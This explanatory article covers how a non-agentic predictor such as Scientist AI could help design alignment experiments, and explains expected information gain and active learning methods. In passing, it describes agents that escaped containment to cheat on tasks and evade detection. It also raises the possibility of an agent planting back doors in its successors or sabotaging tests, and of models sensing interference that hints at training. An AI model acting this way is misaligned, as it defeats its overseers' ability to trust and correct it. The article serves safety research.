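# Designing and running alignment experiments with an AI that only predicts

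## What is a non-agentic predictor, and which parts of an experiment does it leave to others?

A non-agentic predictor is an AI that returns probabilities for the statements people ask it about. It takes no actions, and its developers train it to have no goals in the world. The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is now building it. Its designers hope it could speed up science, including alignment research, without handing the research to an AI that acts on its own. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In much of this work, researchers run experiments in which they train models under different conditions, question them, and look inside them. Running an experiment is an action, so someone or something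 other than the predictor has to do it.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a language model (train a finished model further) on a dataset of sales conversations. A safety researcher suspects the dataset will make the model deceptive. The obvious test is to fine-tune one copy on the sales data and another on neutral conversations, then ask both questions whose true answers the researcher knows. The table divides this test into six steps and shows what a system that only answers questions could contribute to each.

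| Step | In the example | What a question-answering system can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Form hypotheses | The data teach deceit in general, or only exaggeration about products, or nothing new | A probability for each hypothesis, once someone has written it down |
| Propose experiments | Test the copies on product questions, or on medical ones | Nothing, unless another component or a person drafts the proposals |
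| Choose one | Medical questions, because the first two hypotheses disagree about them | The predicted results of each test under each hypothesis |
| Run it | Train both copies and put the questions to them | Nothing |
| Record the result | Store the answers and count the false ones | Nothing, though it can estimate how likely the count is to mislead |
| Update | Revise the three probabilities | The revised probabilities |

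Updating is the only step that a non-agentic predictor can finish alone. It can help choose an experiment, because its predicted results are used to calculate expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment should bring. But a person or a program has to ask for the predictions and act on the answer.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same cycle and leaves it to humans to "perform or simulate" the experiments. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later overview, considers two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would look for an experiment to separate them, but Scientist AI would only average over them, since nothing in it pushes toward resolving the question. People therefore have to decide to look for such an experiment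 as well as run it.

### Experiments inside networks and experiments on training

Interpretability experiments, the first of two kinds of alignment experiment that matter here, intervene inside a trained network. A network turns its input into an output through long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can change some of these numbers during a run and see how the output changes. In one of LawZero's own studies, summarized on its *Research* page, researchers either masked activations or added random noise to them at one sentence of a text, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could all locate the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that can detect such interference might also detect that it is in training.

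In a training experiment, researchers vary the data, the reward or the order of training, produce a model under each condition, and compare the models' behavior. The sales-data test is one example. Intervening on a model's activations takes about as long as getting an ordinary answer from it, whereas training a large model can occupy many processors for days or weeks. Much of the appeal of a predictor is that it could identify which training runs are worth doing before researchers start them.

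### The parts of Scientist AI

The 2025 proposal combined a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions using those theories. Fornasiere and colleagues later called these components a generator and an estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the fullest technical account, calls them the Explainer and the Predictor and places both inside a deployment layer made of a scaffold and a guardrail.

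The design is based on a view of agency from Fornasiere and colleagues, who divide it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

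The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In the example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. Ordinary language models also compute probabilities internally, but those measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, which is a different thing from how likely a claim is to be true. A query can also carry a context. For a statement *y* in context *x*, the Predictor's output *Q*(*y* | *x*) should approximate

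*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *P*₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data, and *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* observations. *P*ₙ is the posterior: the probabilities given to hypotheses after the available data have been taken into account. If the researcher starts at 0.2 that the sales data cause deception, and the test then gives a result with probability 0.9 if they do and 0.3 if they do not, the posterior is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

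A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of a hundred statements that it puts at 0.7, about seventy turn out true. If three in ten fine-tuning datasets cause deception, a predictor that answers 0.3 for every dataset is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Bengio and colleagues want more than calibration on average. They worry most about confident falsehoods, and they prove that, with enough computation, it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be highly confident when the true posterior is not. When they call the Predictor honest, they mean that its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. It can still be wrong, because the posterior itself can be mistaken when there is too little data, and the Predictor can fail to match the posterior when it has too little computing power.

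The Explainer handles questions that are too hard for a single quick estimate. It proposes intermediate statements, the Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system averages over several samples. An intermediate statement might be a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture or, for the sales data, a claim that the model has learned to treat the questioner's approval as success. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer does not have to meet the same standard of neutrality as the Predictor, because the Predictor evaluates whatever the Explainer produces. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

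The scaffold is ordinary, inspectable program code that calls the Predictor and controls how its answers are used. It includes a check called the guardrail. LawZero illustrates this check with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In this example, releasing it carries a 30% risk of harm, far above any sensible threshold, so the user receives only a symbol meaning "no prediction". Bengio and colleagues would also apply the check to proposed experiments, to screen out dangerous or unethical ones.

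### Separating claims from facts

A model trained to continue human text picks up the writers' purposes and their many false claims. LawZero addresses this with contextualization, which records "someone claimed X" separately from "X is true". If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the dataset records that the society wrote this, and where and when. This record is true even if the claim is false. The claim becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity whose probability the Predictor has to infer from everything else.

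Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, only direct measurements, outputs of executed computations and proven statements may enter the dataset as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, with its source, venue and date. Many machine learning results qualify as facts because they are outputs of executed code. The log of the honesty test would count as a fact, while a blog post reporting the same test would count as a claim. If the fine-tuned model answers that it would never mislead a customer, the log establishes only that the model produced that sentence.

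The hypothesis the researcher cares about is harder to assess, because a log can record false answers but not an intention to deceive. Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions and beliefs as unobservable variables, for which we can at best infer a probability. They argue that the Predictor converges on the posterior for observable statements, but for unobservable ones they claim only that it can determine whether the posterior lies inside a given interval. They also assume that a Predictor will answer factual questions well in areas where its data consist almost entirely of claims, and they say this still needs empirical testing.

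### Consequence invariance

A predictor trained on accurate data could still have an incentive to influence the outcome. LawZero compares this to a footballer who forecasts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive by requiring that no training signal depend on what happens in the world after the predictor's answers are used. More formally, Fornasiere and colleagues require every update to the estimator to be the same whatever utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) one assigns to the downstream effects of its predictions.

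The requirement excludes reward for good results, and Bengio and colleagues also forbid choosing between versions of the Predictor by their error after deployment. If LawZero released two versions to safety teams and kept the one whose forecasts turned out better, the selection would favor a version whose answers nudged events toward its own forecasts, even if no one had rewarded any particular outcome. For the same reason, training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, when someone asks for them, and the guardrail depends on its doing so.

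### The case for using a predictor in alignment research

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a tool for scientists, as a guardrail on AI agents, and as a research aid for building smarter AI more safely. For the third use, they ask whether it is possible to design a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than humans) with assurance that it is safe, or whether there is some fundamental obstacle, and, if it is possible, how to do it. An experiment might help settle narrower parts of these questions, such as whether the assurances could be firm or only probabilistic. They want answers partly because a safe superintelligent agent might one day be needed to defend against a rogue one.

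The argument for putting these questions to a predictor is that an AI agent with goals of its own is harder to trust, because it has a stake in how its successors turn out. If it were asked to help design them, it might propose code with back doors that its human colleagues cannot find. In the sales-data example, the sabotage could be as ordinary as a test whose questions happen to miss the kind of lie the model tells.

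This worry is less hypothetical than it was in 2025. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents from mid-2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to evade detection. Bengio hypothesizes that AI systems pick up human goals by imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on rewards, produces systems that seek whatever earned reward.

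The case for trusting Scientist AI more than an agent needs a separate argument, and Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem. It bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training loss, and the factor by which training can enlarge that share. They give reasons to expect both to be small but have not measured either. The theorem does not cover harm from unintentional errors caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. A Predictor with no motive for sabotage can therefore still lead researchers to run the wrong experiment, and the back-door problem returns if a coding agent writes the training script. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside assessment, accordingly treats the Predictor as one control among several and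 proposes pairing it with independent verification.

### The state of the project in late 2026

LawZero has funding and computing power, but its work on Scientist AI has so far been mostly theoretical. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said were for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail on other companies' models. Any help with designing experiments would come later, if at all.

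The 2025 proposal described adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term and training a full Scientist AI from scratch in the long term. Neither that proposal nor the two 2026 papers on the design report results from a trained Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way and say a central problem is still open, namely how to get accurate answers about what would happen if the estimator gave one answer rather than another. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for contextualization but give no complete algorithm for meeting them.

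## How can predicted probabilities show which experiment is worth running?

In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to define a measure of the information an experiment provides, which let statisticians rank experiments by their predicted results. He intended it for experiments run to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. Most researchers now call the measure expected information gain, though Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, still call it "Lindley's measure". It is the foundation of Bayesian experimental design, in which researchers choose experiments using an explicit probability model of their outcomes. A non-agentic predictor, such as the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed, could be useful here because the measure depends only on probabilities.

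### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

Now suppose a researcher has several hypotheses *h* and is considering an experiment *e* with possible outcomes *y*. The expected information gain is

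EIG(*e*) = *H*[*P*(*y* | *e*)] − Σ *P*(*h*) *H*[*P*(*y* | *h*, *e*)],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. The first term is the entropy of the predicted outcome. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the researcher already knew which hypothesis was true. That remainder is noise, such as chance variation in the answers a model gives. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true.

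The same quantity can also be written as the average fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses:

EIG(*e*) = *H*[*P*(*h*)] − Σ *P*(*y* | *e*) *H*[*P*(*h* | *y*, *e*)],

where the sum now runs over the outcomes. The two forms always agree, but Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain why the first is usually easier to compute. Outcomes tend to be simpler than hypotheses, and the second form requires a new posterior for every possible outcome of every candidate experiment.

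A predictor can supply every term in the formula. *P*(*h*) is the probability it gives that a hypothesis is true. *P*(*y* | *h*, *e*) is the probability it gives an outcome when the context contains the hypothesis and a description of the experiment. Averaging *P*(*y* | *h*, *e*) over the hypotheses, weighted by *P*(*h*), gives *P*(*y* | *e*). A scaffold could collect these probabilities for hundreds of candidate experiments and calculate the formula for each without running any of them, though the formula can only rank experiments that are already on the list.

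### A worked example

Suppose a model shows some unwanted behavior, and a researcher gives two explanations a 50% chance each: the behavior depends on a single internal direction (one pattern across the activations), or it is spread across many parts of the network. Experiment A removes the direction and checks whether the behavior disappears. Experiment B is another behavioral test, which the model either passes or fails.

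| | A: remove the direction | B: another behavioral test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result if the behavior depends on one direction | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a positive result if it is spread out | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Overall probability of a positive result | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the predicted outcome | 0.9928 bits | 0.9928 bits |
| Average entropy once the true hypothesis is known | 0.5955 bits | 0.9855 bits |
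| Expected information gain | 0.397 bits | 0.007 bits |

For A, the average entropy is half of *H*(0.9) plus half of *H*(0.2), or (0.469 + 0.722)/2. For B, it is half of *H*(0.6) plus half of *H*(0.5), or (0.971 + 1)/2.

The researcher is equally unsure how the two experiments will turn out, but A is more than fifty times as informative as B. If A makes the behavior disappear, the probability of the single-direction hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and if the behavior persists, it falls to 0.11. B can only move it to 0.55 or 0.44. Nearly all the uncertainty about B's outcome is noise that would remain even if the researcher knew the right explanation. An experiment is therefore informative when the hypotheses predict different outcomes, not merely when its outcome is uncertain.

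The compute each experiment needs can change the ranking. Suppose A takes 50 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and B takes one. Their yields per GPU-hour are then nearly the same, at 0.0079 bits for A and 0.0073 for B. But fifty runs of B would not yield fifty times as much as one, because later runs partly repeat what earlier ones showed. Even if the runs are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, fifty of them yield about 0.3 bits, compared with about 0.4 from A, so A is still the better use of 50 GPU-hours. Dividing by GPU-hours also treats every bit as equally valuable, whereas a result's value depends on what someone would decide differently because of it.

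A single inaccurate probability can lead the team to choose the wrong experiment. Suppose the predictor had wrongly assigned a probability of 0.6, instead of 0.2, to A making a spread-out behavior disappear. A's expected information gain would fall from 0.397 to 0.091 bits, and B would look four times better per GPU-hour.

### Choosing data by disagreement

Machine learning researchers face a similar choice when labels are expensive. In active learning, they next collect the data they expect to improve a model most. Each unlabeled input is a candidate experiment, and its label is the outcome.

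The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, picks the input whose predicted label is most uncertain. It uses only the first term of the formula, so it would score A and B equally. Houlsby and colleagues describe toy demonstrations in which this kind of rule repeatedly queries points near the boundary between two classes or in regions where the labels are noisy. If those labels are in fact unpredictable, the model learns little from collecting more of them.

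Their alternative, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), uses the full formula, with the model's parameters as the hypotheses. It favors inputs on which the model as a whole is uncertain but each plausible setting of its parameters gives a confident answer. This happens only when the settings disagree, which is where the method gets its name.

BALD has its own weakness, because information about parameters may be useless for the predictions people care about. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove this with an extreme case in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. In their example, someone wants to predict an unknown curve only between 0 and 1. Measuring the curve at more and more points, spaced further and further apart, can give unlimited information about the curve while the information about the interval from 0 to 1 shrinks to zero.

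They propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead. EPIG measures how much the label of a candidate input is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label of a target input, averaged over the targets that matter:

EPIG(*x*) = average over *x*\* of { *H*[*P*(*y*\* | *x*\*)] − Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) *H*[*P*(*y*\* | *x*\*, *x*, *y*)] }.

Here *x* is the candidate, *x*\* is a target, *y* and *y*\* are their labels, and the sum runs over the candidate's possible labels. In a simulated test with 100,000 unlabeled inputs and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random selection because it kept selecting extreme and irrelevant inputs. EPIG performed well despite the large pool. EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest in another test, where the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still performed well there when the researchers drew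 the targets from the mixed pool without specifying which digits mattered.

The same distinction applies to the experiment on the internal direction if the researcher mainly wants to know whether a monitor that watches the direction will catch the behavior in use. Suppose the monitor works with probability 0.8 if the behavior depends on one direction and 0.3 if it is spread out. Experiment A then provides 0.397 bits of information about the explanation but only 0.092 bits about the monitor. Even learning the true explanation would provide just 0.191 bits about the monitor, so testing the monitor directly might be a better use of the time.

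Prediction-oriented gain may also suit a non-agentic predictor because it can be computed without representing the predictor's parameters as hypotheses. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to fill in missing labels in a table from the labeled rows they receive as input. The network stays frozen. For each label a candidate might have, the method gets that label's probability from the network, adds the candidate with that label to the input, and predicts the target again. A candidate scores zero exactly when none of its possible labels would change the prediction.

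A scaffold could do the same with Scientist AI's Predictor by putting an imagined result into the context and asking about the result that matters. Both results can be observable, and Bengio and colleagues make stronger claims about the Predictor for observable results than for hidden explanations. But researchers often want the explanation itself, since it may apply to models and situations they haven't thought to list as targets.

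### Estimating the gain when there are too many outcomes to list

In the worked example, a program can list every hypothesis and outcome and add up the terms. A training run might return a loss curve, scores on dozens of tests and thousands of sampled answers, so it has too many possible outcomes for any program to list. Researchers usually estimate the sum by simulation instead. They draw a hypothesis, draw an outcome from its predictions, record log *P*(*y* | *h*, *e*) − log *P*(*y* | *e*), and average over many draws.

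*P*(*y* | *e*) is hard to compute because it is an average over all the hypotheses. Each simulated outcome therefore needs a second round of simulation, which is why the method is called nested Monte Carlo. With *N* outer draws and *M* inner draws for each, it takes about *N* × *M* evaluations. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mean squared error generally falls no faster than the total computation raised to the power −2/3, compared with −1 for ordinary simulation. Halving the typical error thus takes about eight times the computation instead of four. The estimates are also too high on average. If every evaluation is a query to a large predictor, scoring a single experiment with 1,000 outer draws and 32 inner draws for each would take 32,000 queries.

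A researcher can avoid this by asking about a coarser outcome, such as whether the share of false answers exceeds 10%, so that the calculation involves only two outcomes. Summarizing the data can lose information but can't add any, so the score is a lower limit on how much information the full results would provide.

Another is to train an approximation to the difficult term once and then reuse it. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) introduced four estimators of this type. Rainforth and colleagues describe how such approximations give bounds. If *q* stands for the approximation, then

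average of [log *q*(*h* | *y*, *e*) − log *P*(*h*)] ≤ EIG(*e*) ≤ average of [log *P*(*y* | *h*, *e*) − log *q*(*y* | *e*)].

Both averages are over simulated pairs of hypotheses and outcomes, and each bound becomes exact when its approximation does. If the lower bound for A is above the upper bound for B, A has the higher gain, and there's no need to estimate either gain precisely. A predictor could supply *q*(*h* | *y*, *e*) directly by estimating the probability of a hypothesis with an imagined result in the context. If its estimates were poor, the lower bound would be loose but still valid, as long as the simulated pairs came from the assumed model.

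Researchers can also adjust the experiment itself to raise the lower bound, using the same gradient methods that train neural networks. This works well for continuous choices, such as a dose or a learning rate. Many choices in alignment experiments are discrete, such as which dataset to use or which layer to alter, and Rainforth and colleagues say that methods for handling these need further work.

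Even a good estimator makes some errors, so when a program scores hundreds of candidate experiments, the highest score is likely to be too high by chance. Because the available estimates are biased and noisy, *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) has the experimenter choose a probability distribution over experiments instead of a single experiment.

### One experiment at a time, or several ahead

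Most methods are greedy, meaning they pick the experiment with the highest expected gain, run it, update the probabilities and repeat. This is better than fixing the whole series in advance, because each choice can use the results so far. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the best set of data points is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general), but they cite proofs that a greedy method can choose a set that is close to the best.

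A greedy method, which scores each experiment on its own, can also fail badly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's answer was a lie and has a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe separates lies from honest answers perfectly, but the researcher doesn't know which of its two readings means "lie". Neither reading the probe on the suspect answer nor testing it on a known lie provides any information by itself about whether the suspect answer was a lie. Doing both reveals whether it was, which is a full bit of information. A greedy method would score each step at zero and instead choose something like experiment B, which provides 0.007 bits.

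Planning ahead would find the pair, but the computation grows quickly with each step. With ten candidate experiments and two outcomes each, choosing greedily requires scoring ten experiments. Planning three steps ahead requires scoring 10 × 2 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 4,000 paths at the third step alone.

Deep Adaptive Design, a 2021 method that Rainforth and colleagues review, does this work before the experiments begin. Researchers simulate many complete series of experiments and train a neural network to choose each next experiment from the results so far. Training maximizes the total expected gain of the series, so an experiment that is useless by itself can still be worth running. The trained network then picks each experiment almost instantly. Rainforth and colleagues report that the method has chosen better experiments than greedy methods have, partly because it plans ahead and partly because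 it avoids errors from approximate updating between steps.

The method is worthwhile when people will run the same kind of series many times, as in a survey with thousands of participants. It suits alignment research less well because the hypotheses and available experiments keep changing, so researchers would have to redo the training. Planning two steps ahead for a few promising candidates, including any that calibrate an instrument, would take less work.

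### What happens when language models supply the probabilities

Researchers have already used ordinary language models to supply these probabilities. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applied expected information gain to the game of 20 Questions. One language model asked yes-or-no questions, and another, which knew the target, answered them. Each of the three categories had 100 targets, and the questioner did not see the list.

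On each turn, the system prompted the questioner for a varied set of possible targets, discarded any that conflicted with earlier answers, and gave the rest equal probability. The questioner then proposed several questions, and the system read the model's probability of each answer for each possible target. From these it calculated each question's expected information gain and chose the question with the highest. Simply prompting the model for a good question was much less effective. The full method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points across all the models and categories.

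The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. These are the success rates with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Their standard errors are up to 5 points.

| How the next question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly for a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasoned step by step first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
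| Uncertainty about the answer only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Model picked from the same candidate questions by judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No discarding of contradicted targets | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Probabilities taken in the reverse order | 70% | 55% | 26% |

Using uncertainty alone lowered the score by only 5 points for animals, where most questions have clear answers, but by 22 for celebrities. In a second task, the system could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films. Choosing them by uncertainty was no better than asking the model directly. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate why with a question about someone's favorite ice cream. The answer is hard to predict, but it reveals nothing about films. The full method led to higher-rated recommendations, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model.

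The models also updated their probabilities poorly. After learning that a person was male, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The models also put too much probability on a handful of famous people, who made up most of the 200 guesses the researchers sampled after two answers.

The second fault is incoherence. A single set of beliefs should give the same probabilities whether one first draws a hypothesis and then predicts the answer, or first draws an answer and then infers the hypothesis. A language model gives different ones, and the last row of the table shows how much worse the second procedure did. A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have neither fault. Until one exists, a scaffold could calculate the gain both ways and treat a large difference between the results as a warning.

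Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a version of Battleship in which a captain looks for ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. The captain may fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions, which a partner who can see the ships answers. The researchers collected 126 games from 42 human players, then had language models play on the same boards. Their system translated each question into a short program and ran it on many possible boards to get the probability of a "yes".

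They assumed that 10% of answers would be wrong. If *p* is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and ε is the error rate, the expected information gain of a question is

EIG = *H*(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − *H*(ε).

With ε = 0.1, no question can provide more than 0.531 bits. The same limit would apply to an alignment test with two possible results if the program that grades the model's answers were wrong 10% of the time. Improving the grader might then be more useful than improving the test.

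Choosing questions by expected information gain added as much as 0.227 bits of information per question. For Llama-4-Scout, a small model, it cut the share of questions that could provide no information from 18.5% to 0.2%. But Llama-4-Scout's and GPT-4o's targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03, apparently because neither model could turn the answers into good shots.

Scores rose sharply once the system also calculated where to shoot and whether to ask or fire. It decided whether to ask or fire by comparing the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after one more question. Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, and it beat the human players in 82% of simulated matchups and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from having its questions or shots chosen this way, and the researchers suggest it may already have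 been doing something similar internally.

For alignment research, this means choosing informative experiments won't help much if nobody updates correctly on the results. It also suggests that explicit calculation helps weaker models most, and today's models are stronger than any in these two studies. Calculation would still have an advantage over a strong model's judgment, because people can inspect the probabilities behind a choice. Neither study involved a machine learning experiment, and both games had clear targets and short answers. It is much harder to say what a hypothesis like "the behavior is spread across the network" predicts about a given test.

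### When the true explanation is missing from the list

All of these methods assume that one of the hypotheses is true or nearly true. If none is, the calculation can lead researchers to skip the experiment that would reveal that they are all wrong.

Suppose that in experiment A, removing the direction damages the model so badly that it loses many abilities, including the unwanted behavior. Neither hypothesis on the list allows for this. The team repeats A on three independently trained copies of the model, and the behavior disappears each time. Each result multiplies the odds of the single-direction hypothesis by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so its probability reaches 0.989. Only 0.09 bits of uncertainty remain, and no further experiment can score higher than that, so the team would probably stop there, confident in the wrong explanation.

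The obvious check is to remove a random direction instead. Under both hypotheses, this would seldom stop the behavior, say 5% of the time, so the check has an expected information gain of zero. A control experiment can look worthless in this way when the problem it controls for isn't among the hypotheses. We can add the damage hypothesis with a prior of 10%, leaving 45% for each of the others. If the behavior disappears under this hypothesis 95% of the time in experiment A and 90% of the time in the check, then after the same three results the check has an expected information gain of 0.44 bits, more than A had at the start.

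Rainforth and colleagues describe the same failure in standard statistics. If the model assumes a straight line, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range. Someone who measures only there never finds out that the true relationship is curved. They warn that adaptive methods can occasionally get stuck on similar experiments and produce poor data, because the same faulty model both interprets the results and decides what to collect next.

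The most direct remedy is to keep adding hypotheses. The BED-LLM system generated new ones on every turn, though it was limited to those its language model produced. In Scientist AI, the Explainer might propose alternatives as results come in. A scaffold could also flag any result that was unlikely under every listed hypothesis. That would catch some missing hypotheses, but not the one above, because each result had a probability of 0.9 under the leading hypothesis.

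Another option is to spend part of the budget on experiments chosen at random or by long-standing practice, such as routine controls. This need not be wasteful, since Bickford Smith and colleagues found that random choice beat BALD on a large pool. Rainforth and colleagues say that rules of thumb can be better when no accurate model is available. They also cite a few more formal remedies, including one that allows for a range of models, but describe the research on this problem as limited.

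If a team selects prompts because its hypotheses predict different answers to them, the share of bad answers on those prompts doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, the team would need a separate random sample, or at least a record of how likely each prompt was to be selected so that it could correct for the selection.

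## How could a predictor come up with experiments nobody has listed?

A predictor can rank experiments only after someone has written them down, and nobody can write down all the possible ones. Even in a narrow family of interpretability tests, a researcher might pick one of 5 models, 1,000 sets of prompts, 80 layers, 3 ways of disturbing a layer and 10 things to measure, which makes 12 million possible experiments. Scoring them all by nested simulation, at 32,000 queries each, would take 384 billion queries to the predictor. Most of these experiments would be nearly worthless, and the family leaves out every test that disturbs two layers at once.

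In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues add two neural networks to Scientist AI. An information-gain estimator learns to estimate from an experiment's description how informative the experiment would be. An experiment generator then learns to produce descriptions that the estimator scores highly.

### Training the estimator on imagined experiments

The estimator learns from experiments that nobody runs. Suppose an AI sales assistant gives customers false answers, and researchers have two theories to which the predictor assigns equal probability. Either the activations at layer 20 determine whether the model answers falsely, or the behavior is spread over many layers. Researchers could test this by activation patching, which replaces internal values of a network during a run to see how the output changes. They would record the layer 20 activations while the model answers truthfully,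 copy them into runs where it normally answers falsely, and check whether most of the answers become true.

The procedure makes one training example from three draws:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator samples a candidate experiment, such as the patching test at layer 20. "Exploratory" means that some of the generator's choices are random, so that the training data also cover experiments it would otherwise neglect.
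2. Scientist AI samples a theory relevant to the experiment from its posterior. Say it draws the layer-20 theory.
3. Scientist AI samples an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone has performed the experiment. Say the answers become true.

Scientist AI then estimates the probability of this outcome twice, first assuming the theory is true and then without that assumption. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.55, the estimator's target is log₂(0.9/0.55), or 0.71 bits. The estimator learns to predict this number from the description of the patching test.

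Another pass over the same experiment may draw a different theory or outcome. If patching makes the answers true with probability 0.9 under the layer-20 theory and 0.2 under the other, there are four possibilities:

| Theory drawn | Outcome drawn | Share of draws | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | Answers become true | 45% | 0.71 bits |
| Layer 20 | Answers stay false | 5% | −2.17 bits |
| Spread out | Answers become true | 10% | −1.46 bits |
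| Spread out | Answers stay false | 40% | 0.83 bits |

The weighted average of these values is 0.397 bits, which is the experiment's expected information gain. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of its targets. It also applies what it learns from one description to similar ones, so a few draws for layer 20 help it score layer 21. Once trained, it can score a new experiment in a single step.

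The method depends on the predictor's probabilities being consistent with and without an assumed theory. If the predictor gives 0.45 instead of 0.55 for the outcome without a theory, the average target rises from 0.397 to 0.426 bits. The inflation is proportionally larger for a nearly useless experiment. Experiment B, the behavioral test discussed earlier, had an average target of 0.007 bits, but if the predictor put the overall chance of a positive result at 0.40 instead of 0.55, the average would be 0.073, ten times too high. As long as the probabilities that assume a theory are right, an error in the probability without one can only raise the average. A generator trained on such scores would come to favor experiments for which the predictor's probabilities are inconsistent, and Choudhury and colleagues found that ordinary language models are inconsistent in much this way.

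### From scores to new experiments

Bengio and colleagues chose a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, as the generator. A GFlowNet is trained to sample items with probability proportional to a score, called the reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes the original purpose of GFlowNets as finding a diverse set of candidates for active learning.

A GFlowNet builds each item one choice at a time. For the patching test, it might pick the model, then the prompts, the layer, the intervention and finally the measurement. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) describes this as a flow through a branching network, where each point is a partly built item and each finished item receives flow proportional to its reward. If the rewards for all experiments that use patching add up to 6, and the rewards for all those that erase a layer add up to 2, the GFlowNet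 should choose patching three times out of four. Nobody can compute these sums directly for a large space, so the GFlowNet learns to approximate the split at each branch from the items it has built and their rewards. *Thompson sampling for improved exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) explains that developers usually train a GFlowNet on items drawn from its own choices or from a mixture of those choices and random noise.

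Always taking the highest-scoring experiment would be simpler, but it gives little variety. If a team wants ten experiments to run in parallel, the ten with the best scores may all be near-copies of the patching test with slightly different prompts. The top scores are also the most likely to be overestimates. Sampling spreads the ten over different layers and methods, so fewer are wasted if the estimator is wrong about one kind of experiment.

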